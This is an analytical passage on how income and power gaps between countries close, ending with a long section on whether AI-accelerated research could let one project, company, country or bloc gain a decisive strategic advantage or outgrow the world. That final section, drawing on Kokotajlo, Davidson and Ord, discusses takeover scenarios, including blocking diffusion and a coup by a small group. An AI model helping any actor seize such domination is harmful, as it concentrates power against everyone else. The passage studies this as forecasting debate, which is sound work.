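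Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on 124 countries from 2000 to 2019, leaving out oil producers and countries with fewer than a million people. Each country counted equally, so China and India did not dominate the result. The estimated convergence rate was 0.425 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.156, which makes it very unlikely to be zero. It is also very slow. At that rate, a country needs about 170 years to close half the gap. Their averages by income group show the change more directly:

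| Average growth in income per person, % a year | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Middle-income countries | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| High-income countries | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In the 2010s, low-income countries grew 0.65 percentage points a year faster than high-income ones. At that rate, a 4-to-1 income gap would take more than a century to narrow to 2-to-1. Patel and colleagues also found no meaningful reduction in the overall spread of incomes, which can happen if new shocks open gaps about as fast as old gaps close.

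Much of the improvement came from fewer countries becoming poorer. Over the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries became poorer, compared with 16 percent in each of the two decades after 2000. Middle-income countries did best, growing half to three-quarters of a percentage point faster than their starting income alone would predict. This is evidence against a "middle-income trap", in which countries lose their cheap labour before they learn to innovate.

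Gaps can also narrow because the leaders slow down. Kremer and colleagues found that the richest quarter of countries had the fastest growth in the 1980s and the slowest since. Patel and colleagues think this mattered less than the acceleration in poor countries. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) estimated the income that each country's investment, demography and human capital would support, and found that countries above that level later grew more slowly. In his preferred calculation, this slower growth accounts for close to a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019. The cause may not matter to a follower in a contest for power, but an estimate of how well followers absorb technology should exclude this third.

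The reason poor countries improved is less clear. Their policies and institutions became more like those of rich countries on 17 of the 20 measures that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time. But the same measures became worse at predicting growth. Countries with substantially better scores for political rights in 1985 (by one standard deviation) tended to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. Between 2005 and 2015, there was almost no such relationship. Kremer and colleagues leave two explanations open. Bad institutions may hold a country back only when they are terrible, or economists may have read too much into the older data.

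### The stall since 2015

Some economists doubted from the start that convergence would last. Johnson and Papageorgiou objected in VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence* that the finding was weak and rested on a very short period, which included the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis. Kremer and colleagues admitted it could be a "blip", and Patel and colleagues warned against taking convergence for granted.

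The evidence so far supports the doubters. A Financial Times column republished by Today in the Markets reports that countries' incomes were essentially uncorrelated with their growth from 2015 to 2022, and that poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones after 2019. *How the world's poor stopped catching up* (2024), published in The Economist, also dates the stall to about 2015. Patel and his co-authors have since changed their minds and published *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026).

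The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects nearly a decade without convergence for developing economies other than China and India. It expects their income per person, relative to that of advanced economies, to stay below its 2019 level until after 2028. The World Bank also expects a quarter of developing economies, and half of those affected by conflict or fragility, to be poorer at the end of 2026 than in 2019, according to The Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a lost decade* (2026). All these figures are partly forecasts. The relative income figure also combines countries into a single total, so large economies count for more in it than in the regressions, but both methods show the same direction.

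In the gap equation, the stall could be a run of bad shocks or a fall in the convergence rate itself. The pandemic and the 2026 war in the Middle East, which pushed up energy prices, were certainly shocks, but they came too late to explain a stall that began around 2015. The catching up may itself have been temporary. An article in American Affairs attributes most of the rise in poor countries' incomes to the commodity boom of 2000 to 2015, which Chinese demand helped to drive. The gains stopped when the boom ended. Kremer and colleagues found that the trend towards convergence survived when they removed resource-rich countries, so commodities are unlikely to explain all of the catching up, but the timing fits well enough that they probably explain a large part of it.

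### Countries that the averages hide

An average can improve while many countries never catch up. According to the American Affairs article, East Asia's success has statistically "compensated" for stagnation almost everywhere else, and East Asian industry took over manufacturing that other poor countries might have kept. The American Economic Association's *The convergence hypothesis* (2020) summarises a longer review in which Johnson and Papageorgiou found that most low-income countries could not sustain their growth spurts. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan go further and call catch-up development a "myth".

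By simple counts, most poorer countries have gained on rich ones in recent decades. In a 2018 post for the Center for Global Development, Patel and colleagues found that 65 percent of the 43 countries the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990 had since grown faster than the high-income average, as had 82 percent of the 62 middle-income countries. *Is capitalist core exploiting the periphery, or is it just Deep Roots?*, a response to Hickel and Sullivan, extends the comparison to 2023 with a different grouping of countries. Average income outside the rich "core" rose from 14.4 to 20.4 percent of the core's level even without China, and 63 of 106 countries improved their relative position.

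These counts are enough to reject the claim that only East Asia gained, but the objection is partly right, since 43 of the 106 countries did not improve. Patel and colleagues' estimate of convergence is significantly lower without Asia, and about 0.75 percentage points a year higher without sub-Saharan Africa. *Growing Pains?*, a published comment on Kremer and colleagues' study, points out that inequality within countries rose as countries converged, which makes the convergence less welcome news for the world's poor.

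The evidence is against a rigid version of the club theory, in which the countries left behind are stuck there. Kremer and colleagues found that growth accelerated in all three of the poorer quarters of the income distribution, whereas some theories of poverty traps predict catching up only above a certain income. Some countries also change clubs. The response to Hickel and Sullivan counts 18 formerly peripheral states that have joined the core, including Taiwan, Singapore and Estonia.

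Countries still make smaller moves up during the stall. In July 2026, six countries rose to a higher income class and none fell, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Viet Nam and the Philippines were among those that reached upper-middle income. But statistical revisions helped some of the six. The thresholds are also set in dollars, not relative to the richest countries, so a country can cross one without gaining on them.

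## How rivals close gaps in military and political power

A country can't become more powerful without making some rival less powerful, though it can grow richer without making another country poorer. Success in a war or a negotiation depends on how much force or wealth a state can use relative to its opponent. If the leader is R times as strong as the follower, it holds R/(1 + R) of their combined power. A 4-to-1 lead gives it 80 percent, and a 2-to-1 lead gives it 67 percent.

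Power also depends on the total size of a state's economy. In logarithms, the gap in power is roughly the sum of the gaps in population, income per person, and the share of income each state devotes to power. Diffusion mainly affects income per person. A follower with four times the leader's population matches the leader's total output once its income per person is a quarter of the leader's. If incomes per person become equal, the follower's economy is four times as large. Catching up in income per person can therefore let a follower overtake the leader in total output, whereas in the gap equation it only brings the two level.

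Rivals also respond to each other on purpose. Rich countries had little reason to keep telephones from poor ones, but a state that is losing ground to a rival may arm, look for allies, restrict exports or attack. In the gap equation, shocks don't depend on the size of the gap, but wars and alliances often happen because of the gap.

### Challengers that grow faster

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that states gain power fastest while they industrialise and more slowly afterwards. Because they industrialise at different times, a large country that starts late can overtake a leader that has finished. According to this account, known as power transition theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger closes the gap with the leader.

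Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) places more emphasis on what the leader spends to keep its position. In this theory, a state expands as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so. After that, its position becomes more expensive to hold, while rivals adopt the military and economic techniques that helped it rise. In both theories, a new leader eventually replaces the old one, so neither predicts lasting equality.

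Britain lost its economic lead in this way before the First World War. The table uses estimates from *The World Economy* (2003) by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Britain = 100 | United States, 1870 | United States, 1913 | Germany, 1870 | Germany, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 77 | 108 | 58 | 74 |
| Total output | 98 | 230 | 72 | 106 |

Germany passed Britain in total output while the average German still earned about a quarter less than the average Briton. The American economy went from the same size as Britain's to more than twice as large. Measured in logarithms, faster population growth accounts for about 60 percent of that change, and faster growth in income per person accounts for the other 40 percent. Better use of technology can explain the difference in income growth but can hardly explain the difference in population growth.

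### Ding's diffusion theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. Many other accounts credit rising powers with inventing and then dominating the newest industries. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses in many sectors. Spreading it takes decades and depends less on brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each firm's needs. Ding's theory is about intensity of use, the measure on which Comin and Mestieri found poor countries falling behind.

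Ding's cases include the second industrial revolution, in the decades before 1914. Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and was ahead of the United States in chemistry. British engineers had pioneered many of the early machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. But American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, helped by schools that trained many practical mechanical engineers. According to Ding, the United States, rather than Germany, became the leading economy because it used these methods across so many industries.

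Germany dominated dyes but did not become the leading economy, which supports the theory's claim that winning a new science-based industry was not enough. The case gives weaker support to the claim that machine tools made the difference, because income per person grew nearly as fast in Germany as in the United States. Maddison estimates that from 1870 to 1913 it grew by 1.8 percent a year in the United States, 1.6 percent in Germany and 1.0 percent in Britain.

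Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) compares the three countries' productivity sector by sector. The United States and Germany gained on Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services. Changes in their relative productivity in manufacturing, where machine tools should have mattered most, contributed little. Ding could reply that machine tools had already given American factories their advantage before 1870, but then machine tools would explain the American head start in manufacturing better than they explain how the United States overtook Britain.

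### Recovery after defeat

The gap equation predicts that the effect of a large shock, such as a lost war, will fade. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, tested this on 32 cases of winners, losers and neutrals. They measured a country's power by its total output and compared that output with the level expected from its pre-war growth. Major wars had only marginal effects on winners and neutrals. Losers fell well behind at first, but the effects disappeared within 15 to 20 years, a recovery that Organski and Kugler named the "phoenix factor".

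If nine-tenths of the loss is gone after 15 to 20 years, the convergence rate λ is between 0.12 and 0.15 per year. That is several times the rate of 0.02 for US states and close to the textbook growth model's rate of 0.126 for physical capital alone. The match may be partly luck, but it is plausible because war destroys factories and railways faster than it destroys skills. Survivors who know how to run a steel industry can rebuild one far sooner than a country that never had one can build its first.

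Britain received more Marshall Plan aid than West Germany but grew more slowly, so American aid is not an obvious alternative explanation for the recoveries after 1945.

The phoenix factor is weaker evidence for the convergence view than it first appears. A loser returns to its own earlier growth path, so if that path was below the winner's, the old gap returns. Some losers don't survive. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, and later growth in Austria and Hungary did not restore it as a great power. Economic recovery also doesn't always bring equal political power. West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies by the late 1960s, but both relied on the United States for protection and neither had nuclear weapons.

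### Alliances against the strongest

Weaker states can close a gap much faster by joining forces. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will do so whenever one state threatens to dominate the rest, so lasting domination should be rare.

Suppose the leader has 40 percent of all power and four other states have 15 percent each. Together, the four outweigh the leader by 60 to 40. If one stays out, the other three are still ahead by 45 to 40, but if two stay out, the alliance is behind by 30 to 40. Poor coordination may also weaken an alliance. If it reduces the members' combined strength by a fifth, three states are no longer enough, because they trail the leader by 36 to 40. The leader then needs to bribe or frighten only one state into staying out.

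A state may be tempted to stay out of a fight against a stronger power, because it still benefits if others win. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) gives further reasons why balancing fails. States are often unsure which rival is the real threat, and an alliance against one may help another become dominant. Reforms that would strengthen a state can also hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them. In ancient China, the state of Qin set its rivals against each other and then conquered the last six between 230 and 221 BCE.

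*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checks the theory against eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than two thousand years. The companion book by Kaufman and colleagues presents the same research, with cases ranging from the Assyrian Empire and the rise of Rome to East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Balancing often failed, and one state came to dominate "over and over again". A balance was more likely to last where new powers kept entering from the edges, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Domination was more likely where a conqueror could govern the territory it took and draw strength from it.

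How common domination looks depends partly on where historians draw a system's borders. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the Parthian Empire to its east stayed independent. A historian who treated Rome and Parthia as two great powers in one larger system would find more balance. Most of the cases come from farming societies, where more land meant more wealth and soldiers, and scholars disagree about whether conquest is still profitable in modern economies. The research is strong evidence against a universal tendency towards balance, but it cannot show how likely domination is today.

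Europe offers the best support for the theory that states ally against the most powerful among them, but even there it holds only under certain conditions. A conference paper by Levy and Thompson (2007) reports that over five centuries, European great powers regularly allied against the leading land power when it came close to dominating the continent, but not when it was weaker. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that such alliances were much rarer against the leading sea power. When global power was more concentrated, these alliances were fewer and smaller, and more states sided with the leader. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want markets more than their rivals' territory, which would also explain why no grand alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War.

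The political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes that the strong versions of balance-of-power theory cannot withstand the evidence, in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva post announcing a review of four books. A weaker version may survive, in which states still face pressure to balance but a balance does not necessarily result. That version is much too weak to support the convergence view.

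### Why weapons spread at different speeds

Weaker states can also copy the leader's weapons. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group must change how it recruits and operates to use it. Some old and well-organised groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it.

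High costs favour states that are already rich and strong, but when a new technology requires deep reorganisation, newcomers can have the advantage because they have fewer old habits and careers to protect. Even with free access to a design, the gap may therefore remain, or a younger rival may move ahead.

In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying military technology has become harder. An imitator gains an advantage only if it can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how leaks out. Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, but by 1913 the Japanese navy had commissioned battleships that surpassed British ones in speed and tonnage.

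Weapons have become far more complex. Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, and in a jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Much of the knowledge needed to make the parts work together exists only in the experience of teams, so a spy who steals the blueprints doesn't get it.

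Their two main cases fit the argument. Britain's *Dreadnought*, the first of a new kind of fast battleship armed mainly with heavy guns, entered service in 1906, and Germany's first equivalent followed in 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. On these dates, the lead in years grew from three to twelve, although China had advantages that Imperial Germany lacked, including cyber espionage. Two cases are few for such a broad claim, and they differ in many ways besides complexity.

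Robert Farley objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments also slow the spread of technology with export controls, patents and treaties. Governments would have less need for such rules if complexity were enough to stop imitation. Farley adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, which lets a follower buy what it can't yet build. Japan did this during its rise when it ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō*, completed in 1913, from the British firm Vickers.

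MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's present capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from elsewhere, by buying it, stealing it, reverse-engineering it or adapting it from civilian industry. This is compatible with the difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe, because in the Nelson–Phelps model a country that only copies can come close to the frontier without ever reaching it.

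A follower may not need the same weapons as the leader to narrow a military gap. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, and China backed down. China has since developed missiles that could sink carriers so close to its coast. According to NDU Press (2022), the United States is highly unlikely to respond in the same way again. China has therefore narrowed the gap around Taiwan without first matching the American carrier fleet, but the missiles do not let it send its own forces across the world.

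### The slow spread of nuclear weapons

Technical difficulty alone explains little about how nuclear weapons spread. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had a weapon by about 1967. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa built its first bomb around 1979, Pakistan could build one by the late 1980s and tested in 1998, and North Korea tested in 2006. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which left nine nuclear states.

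Five states had the bomb after 19 years, and it took another 42 years for the number of states that had ever built one to reach ten. If adoption had followed an S-curve, it should have sped up at this early stage. The rate of spread depended as much on what states wanted and what others would tolerate as on what they could build. The basic technology dates from the 1940s, and North Korea built a bomb while desperately poor. Germany and Japan could have built bombs but chose not to. Many governments accepted American protection instead, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 or feared the reaction of their neighbours.

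Among states that did build the bomb, the first test was a poor guide to the size of the arsenal. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2010* (2010), estimate that the United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and the Soviet Union 5, a ratio of 60 to 1. The ratio fell to about 12 to 1 in 1960 and 2 to 1 in 1970, and the Soviet Union caught up in the late 1970s. In the gap equation, these ratios give a λ of about 5 percent a year in the 1950s and 11 percent in the 1960s.

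Warhead counts overstate the difference in power between nuclear rivals. A state that can destroy several of its enemy's cities after being attacked already has a strong deterrent, and thousands of extra warheads add much less. A state that is behind can therefore gain most of the protection long before it has as many warheads as its rival.

### When power gaps close

Most of these processes take decades, and the follower must stay independent in the meantime. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. Qin, by contrast, conquered its rivals before they could catch up. A high convergence rate helps a follower only if the leader cannot or will not strike first, or if allies or a deterrent protect the follower while it catches up.

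A country that closes a gap through extra effort can fall behind again. The Soviet Union matched American military strength with a much smaller economy by spending a far larger share of its output on its armed forces, which left less for everything else. Gilli and Gilli note that it could not keep up with American military technology from the late 1970s onward. A challenger that catches up through economic growth has a more durable position, especially if it has a large population.

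China's large population lifted its total output above America's in the mid-2010s, measured by what its currency buys at home, but its income per person is still only about a third as high, so observers disagree about how much of the gap it has closed. In a 2023 article, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States remained "safely above China" and that the world had no second pole of comparable power. A reply published by the Cato Institute accepts that the United States is still the strongest country but argues that their own indicators point to the end of the unipolar era.

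Gilpin and others point out that a state's strength declines the further it has to send its forces. A challenger can therefore reach parity near its own borders while the leader is still well ahead everywhere else.

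## What happens to a lead when progress accelerates

Most historical convergence rates come from times when the frontier advanced by a few percent a year. If AI took over much of the work of research, the frontier might advance ten or a hundred times faster, while the people who copy, leak and steal technology kept working at their old pace. Followers who had always stayed within reach of the leader might then fall too far behind to catch up.

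### A thirty-year lead in three years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He gave this estimate while accepting the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought that such a gradual "soft takeoff" would stop anyone from taking over the world, because many projects would advance together and weaker ones could unite against the strongest.

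Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 together. No state had a 30-year lead over its actual rivals. But if progress speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead would match a 30-year lead at the old pace, and if it speeds up a hundredfold, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough.

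There is historical reason to doubt that a thirty-year lead gives lasting control, though it may win battles. The industry of 1910 could hardly have supplied the fuel and spare parts that the tanks of 1939 needed. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the United States still failed in the long run.

A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project keeps some innovations secret, publishes others and can use all published ones. If 1,000 innovations are public, a leader with 100 secret ones can use 1,100, and a rival with 50 secret ones can use 1,050. The other projects may have far more secrets in total, but no single project can use them all. The leader has slightly more to build on, so it innovates slightly faster and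 its advantage grows.

Secrets can escape through leaks, spies and sales. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little when research speeds up, because people and institutions would still move at human speed. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. A project may not need to sell its technology to stay funded, since investors have supported unprofitable AI companies for years. Christiano objected that a project that sells its technology can reinvest the revenue, so one that hoards it will soon have less money than its competitors. A government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, so the objection applies more to companies than to major powers.

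In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is far short of 30 years.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step, the claim that the leader had a good chance of keeping its lead throughout the takeoff. He had confused the leader's lead in clock time with its lead in ideas, the number of ideas it has that the follower lacks.

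Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. If both speed up by 3 metres per second every second, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. But the second car passes every point on the road three seconds after the first. Likewise, if two projects keep all their ideas secret and follow the same accelerating path, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays the same.

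The clock-time lead shrinks if the projects also share ideas. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets 90 percent from public research, which advances both projects. Suppose both gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public, and the follower gains the same 900 plus 90 of its own. After three years the leader is 330 ideas ahead, slightly more than before, but the follower can gain that many in four months.

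At ten times the old speed, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of progress at the old speed, about the same as before the acceleration. The original argument assumed that a three-year lead could last through the speed-up and become the equivalent of thirty years, which would require the leader to be about 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of all progress, getting that far ahead is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

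Kokotajlo did not withdraw the claim that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, or that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. A leader that produces much of the progress itself could still pull away. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage.

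### Why both sides can cite the same acceleration

The two measures split in the same way in the Nelson–Phelps model of catching up, where the follower closes a share c of the remaining distance each year. The table shows what happens when the frontier's growth rate g rises from 0.02 to 0.2, depending on how much c rises too.

| Frontier growth g, per year | Copying rate c, per year | Leader's long-run advantage | Clock-time lead, in years |
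|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.4-to-1 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 5-to-1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.3-to-1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4-to-1 | 1.7 |

If copying stays at its old pace, the clock-time lead falls from about 17 years to 8, while the leader's advantage rises from 1.4-to-1 to 5-to-1. Most of that rise comes early, with the ratio reaching 2.9-to-1 after five years and 4.1-to-1 after ten. Those who expect convergence and those who expect divergence are therefore both right, because followers now get each technology in half the time but the leader is further ahead at any given moment.

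Whether a lead is better measured in clock time or as a ratio of strength depends on what the follower needs to be safe. If the follower only has to reach a fixed level, such as a working nuclear deterrent, it is vulnerable for the length of the clock-time lead, which faster progress shortens. If its safety depends on relative strength, as in a conventional war, the ratio matters more and faster progress makes the follower's position worse.

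In the last row, copying speeds up as much as invention. The leader's advantage returns to 1.4-to-1, and the follower is less than two years behind. Faster progress therefore increases the leader's advantage only if copying speeds up less than invention does.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

In the table the frontier's growth rate jumps once and then stays the same. Tom Davidson considers growth that accelerates continuously in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size if both grow at the same rate. But once AI and robots can do all human work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, who then produce more output. Davidson argues that growth would then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The example in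 the essay is

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y is a country's output after t years, Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the follower's starting output is 1 and the leader's is 2. If k is 0.03, the follower starts out growing by 3 percent a year and the leader by 6 percent.

| kt | Years, if k = 0.03 | Follower's output | Leader's output | Ratio |
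|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2-to-1 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 2.7-to-1 |
| 0.4 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 10 | 6-to-1 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 1.82 | 20 | 11-to-1 |
| 0.49 | 16.3 | 1.96 | 100 | 51-to-1 |

The clock-time lead is about 17 years in every row. The follower's output is 1/(1 − kt) and the leader's is 2/(1 − 2kt), which equals 1/(1 − (kt + 0.5)). So the leader is 0.5/k years ahead on the same curve, just as the first car is three seconds ahead on the ramp.

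If a leader stays the same number of years ahead, the gap in output widens as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, two countries each grow by 3 percent a year, and the leader's economy is 50 percent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its lead amounts to seven doublings, making its economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

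The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts infinite output for the leader at kt = 0.5. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero. Ord considers this highly unlikely, but shows that growth can be faster than exponential without it.

In a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If a follower starts six months late, the leader's computers are four times as fast as the follower's after three years and nine months, and 16 times as fast just over two months later. But if no doubling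 can take less than three months, the ratio settles at 4-to-1, because six months is then worth two doublings. With a minimum of two weeks, it would rise to about 8,000-to-1. A follower can therefore fall very far behind without infinite growth, and how far depends largely on the shortest possible doubling time.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will accelerate progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds some support in the economics literature for the kind of growth in Davidson's formula, but Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they will compress more than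 ten years into less than one. A follower six months behind lacks a year and a half of ordinary progress if progress runs at three times the normal speed, and five years if it runs at ten times.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, says that shortages of data, computing power or experiments could cut an acceleration short. But the researchers don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

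Faster growth in computing power may also matter less than the ratios suggest. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each increase in computing power improves a model's abilities by less than the one before, so models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. If so, a 50-to-1 lead in computing power could come with a much smaller lead in ability.

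Every acceleration also ends eventually. If the leader reaches the limits of technology, a follower that stays six months behind reaches the same limits six months later. Davidson accepts that the lead would then be temporary, but argues separately that the leader could preserve it by claiming resources in space first.

### Who could outgrow the rest of the world

Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull away, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to pull away, but thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the United States grew eightfold relative to the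 rest of the world, its share would be over 70 percent, and the same growth would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a share of only 1 percent, so it is weak evidence that a much larger economy could grow that much relative to the rest of the world in a few decades.

An alliance could reach half of world output sooner. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce more than half, but the shares listed in the essay add up to only 50.5 percent, so a single defection could end their majority. Even together, they would start only 2 percent ahead of everyone else, which is a lead of eight months at 3 percent annual growth. Output would have to double about every five weeks to fit seven doublings into that time. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible near the limits of technology, but such a small lead would have little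 effect until growth became that fast.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that if an end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That assumes equal losses, though, and a leader that depended more on its partners than they did on it could lose its majority. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and the leader could also cut its ties gradually or threaten to cut them to get better terms. In a later discussion, Davidson added that a monopolist like ASML might wait six months and deal with the follower instead.

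Outgrowing the world could also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. But an alliance has no common government to do this, and an alliance is the only candidate that already has half of world output.

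The timing would be much tighter for a company. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI for nine more months and owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in time. Davidson expects capital to double in about a year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note in the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if the nine months begin after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software.

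Even a country with an enormous economy might not be able to control other countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson conceded that the essay had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology that could disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

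### Whether copying would speed up too

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection and is least certain about this part of the argument. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph showing how performance improved with more computing time. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model they can access, and they can buy robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

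Davidson also expects diffusion because an American lead in AI would give the United States abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore earn a great deal by, for instance, showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. The American government could ban such deals, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and coordinated effort to block diffusion. A bloc might make that effort by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or a small group might make it after seizing power in a coup.

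Kokotajlo doubts that so much effort would be necessary. German engineers might need months or years to take a product apart, understand it and make their own version. If the frontier is moving 100 times faster than before, their version will be obsolete by the time they finish. Once AI systems do all the secret research, rivals also have no human researchers to bribe or replace with spies.

Davidson answered that copiers start with more clues than inventors, so AI that speeds up invention a hundredfold should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo replied that this is true only if the follower has AI of similar quality. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. A follower with weaker AI might then copy too slowly to catch up.

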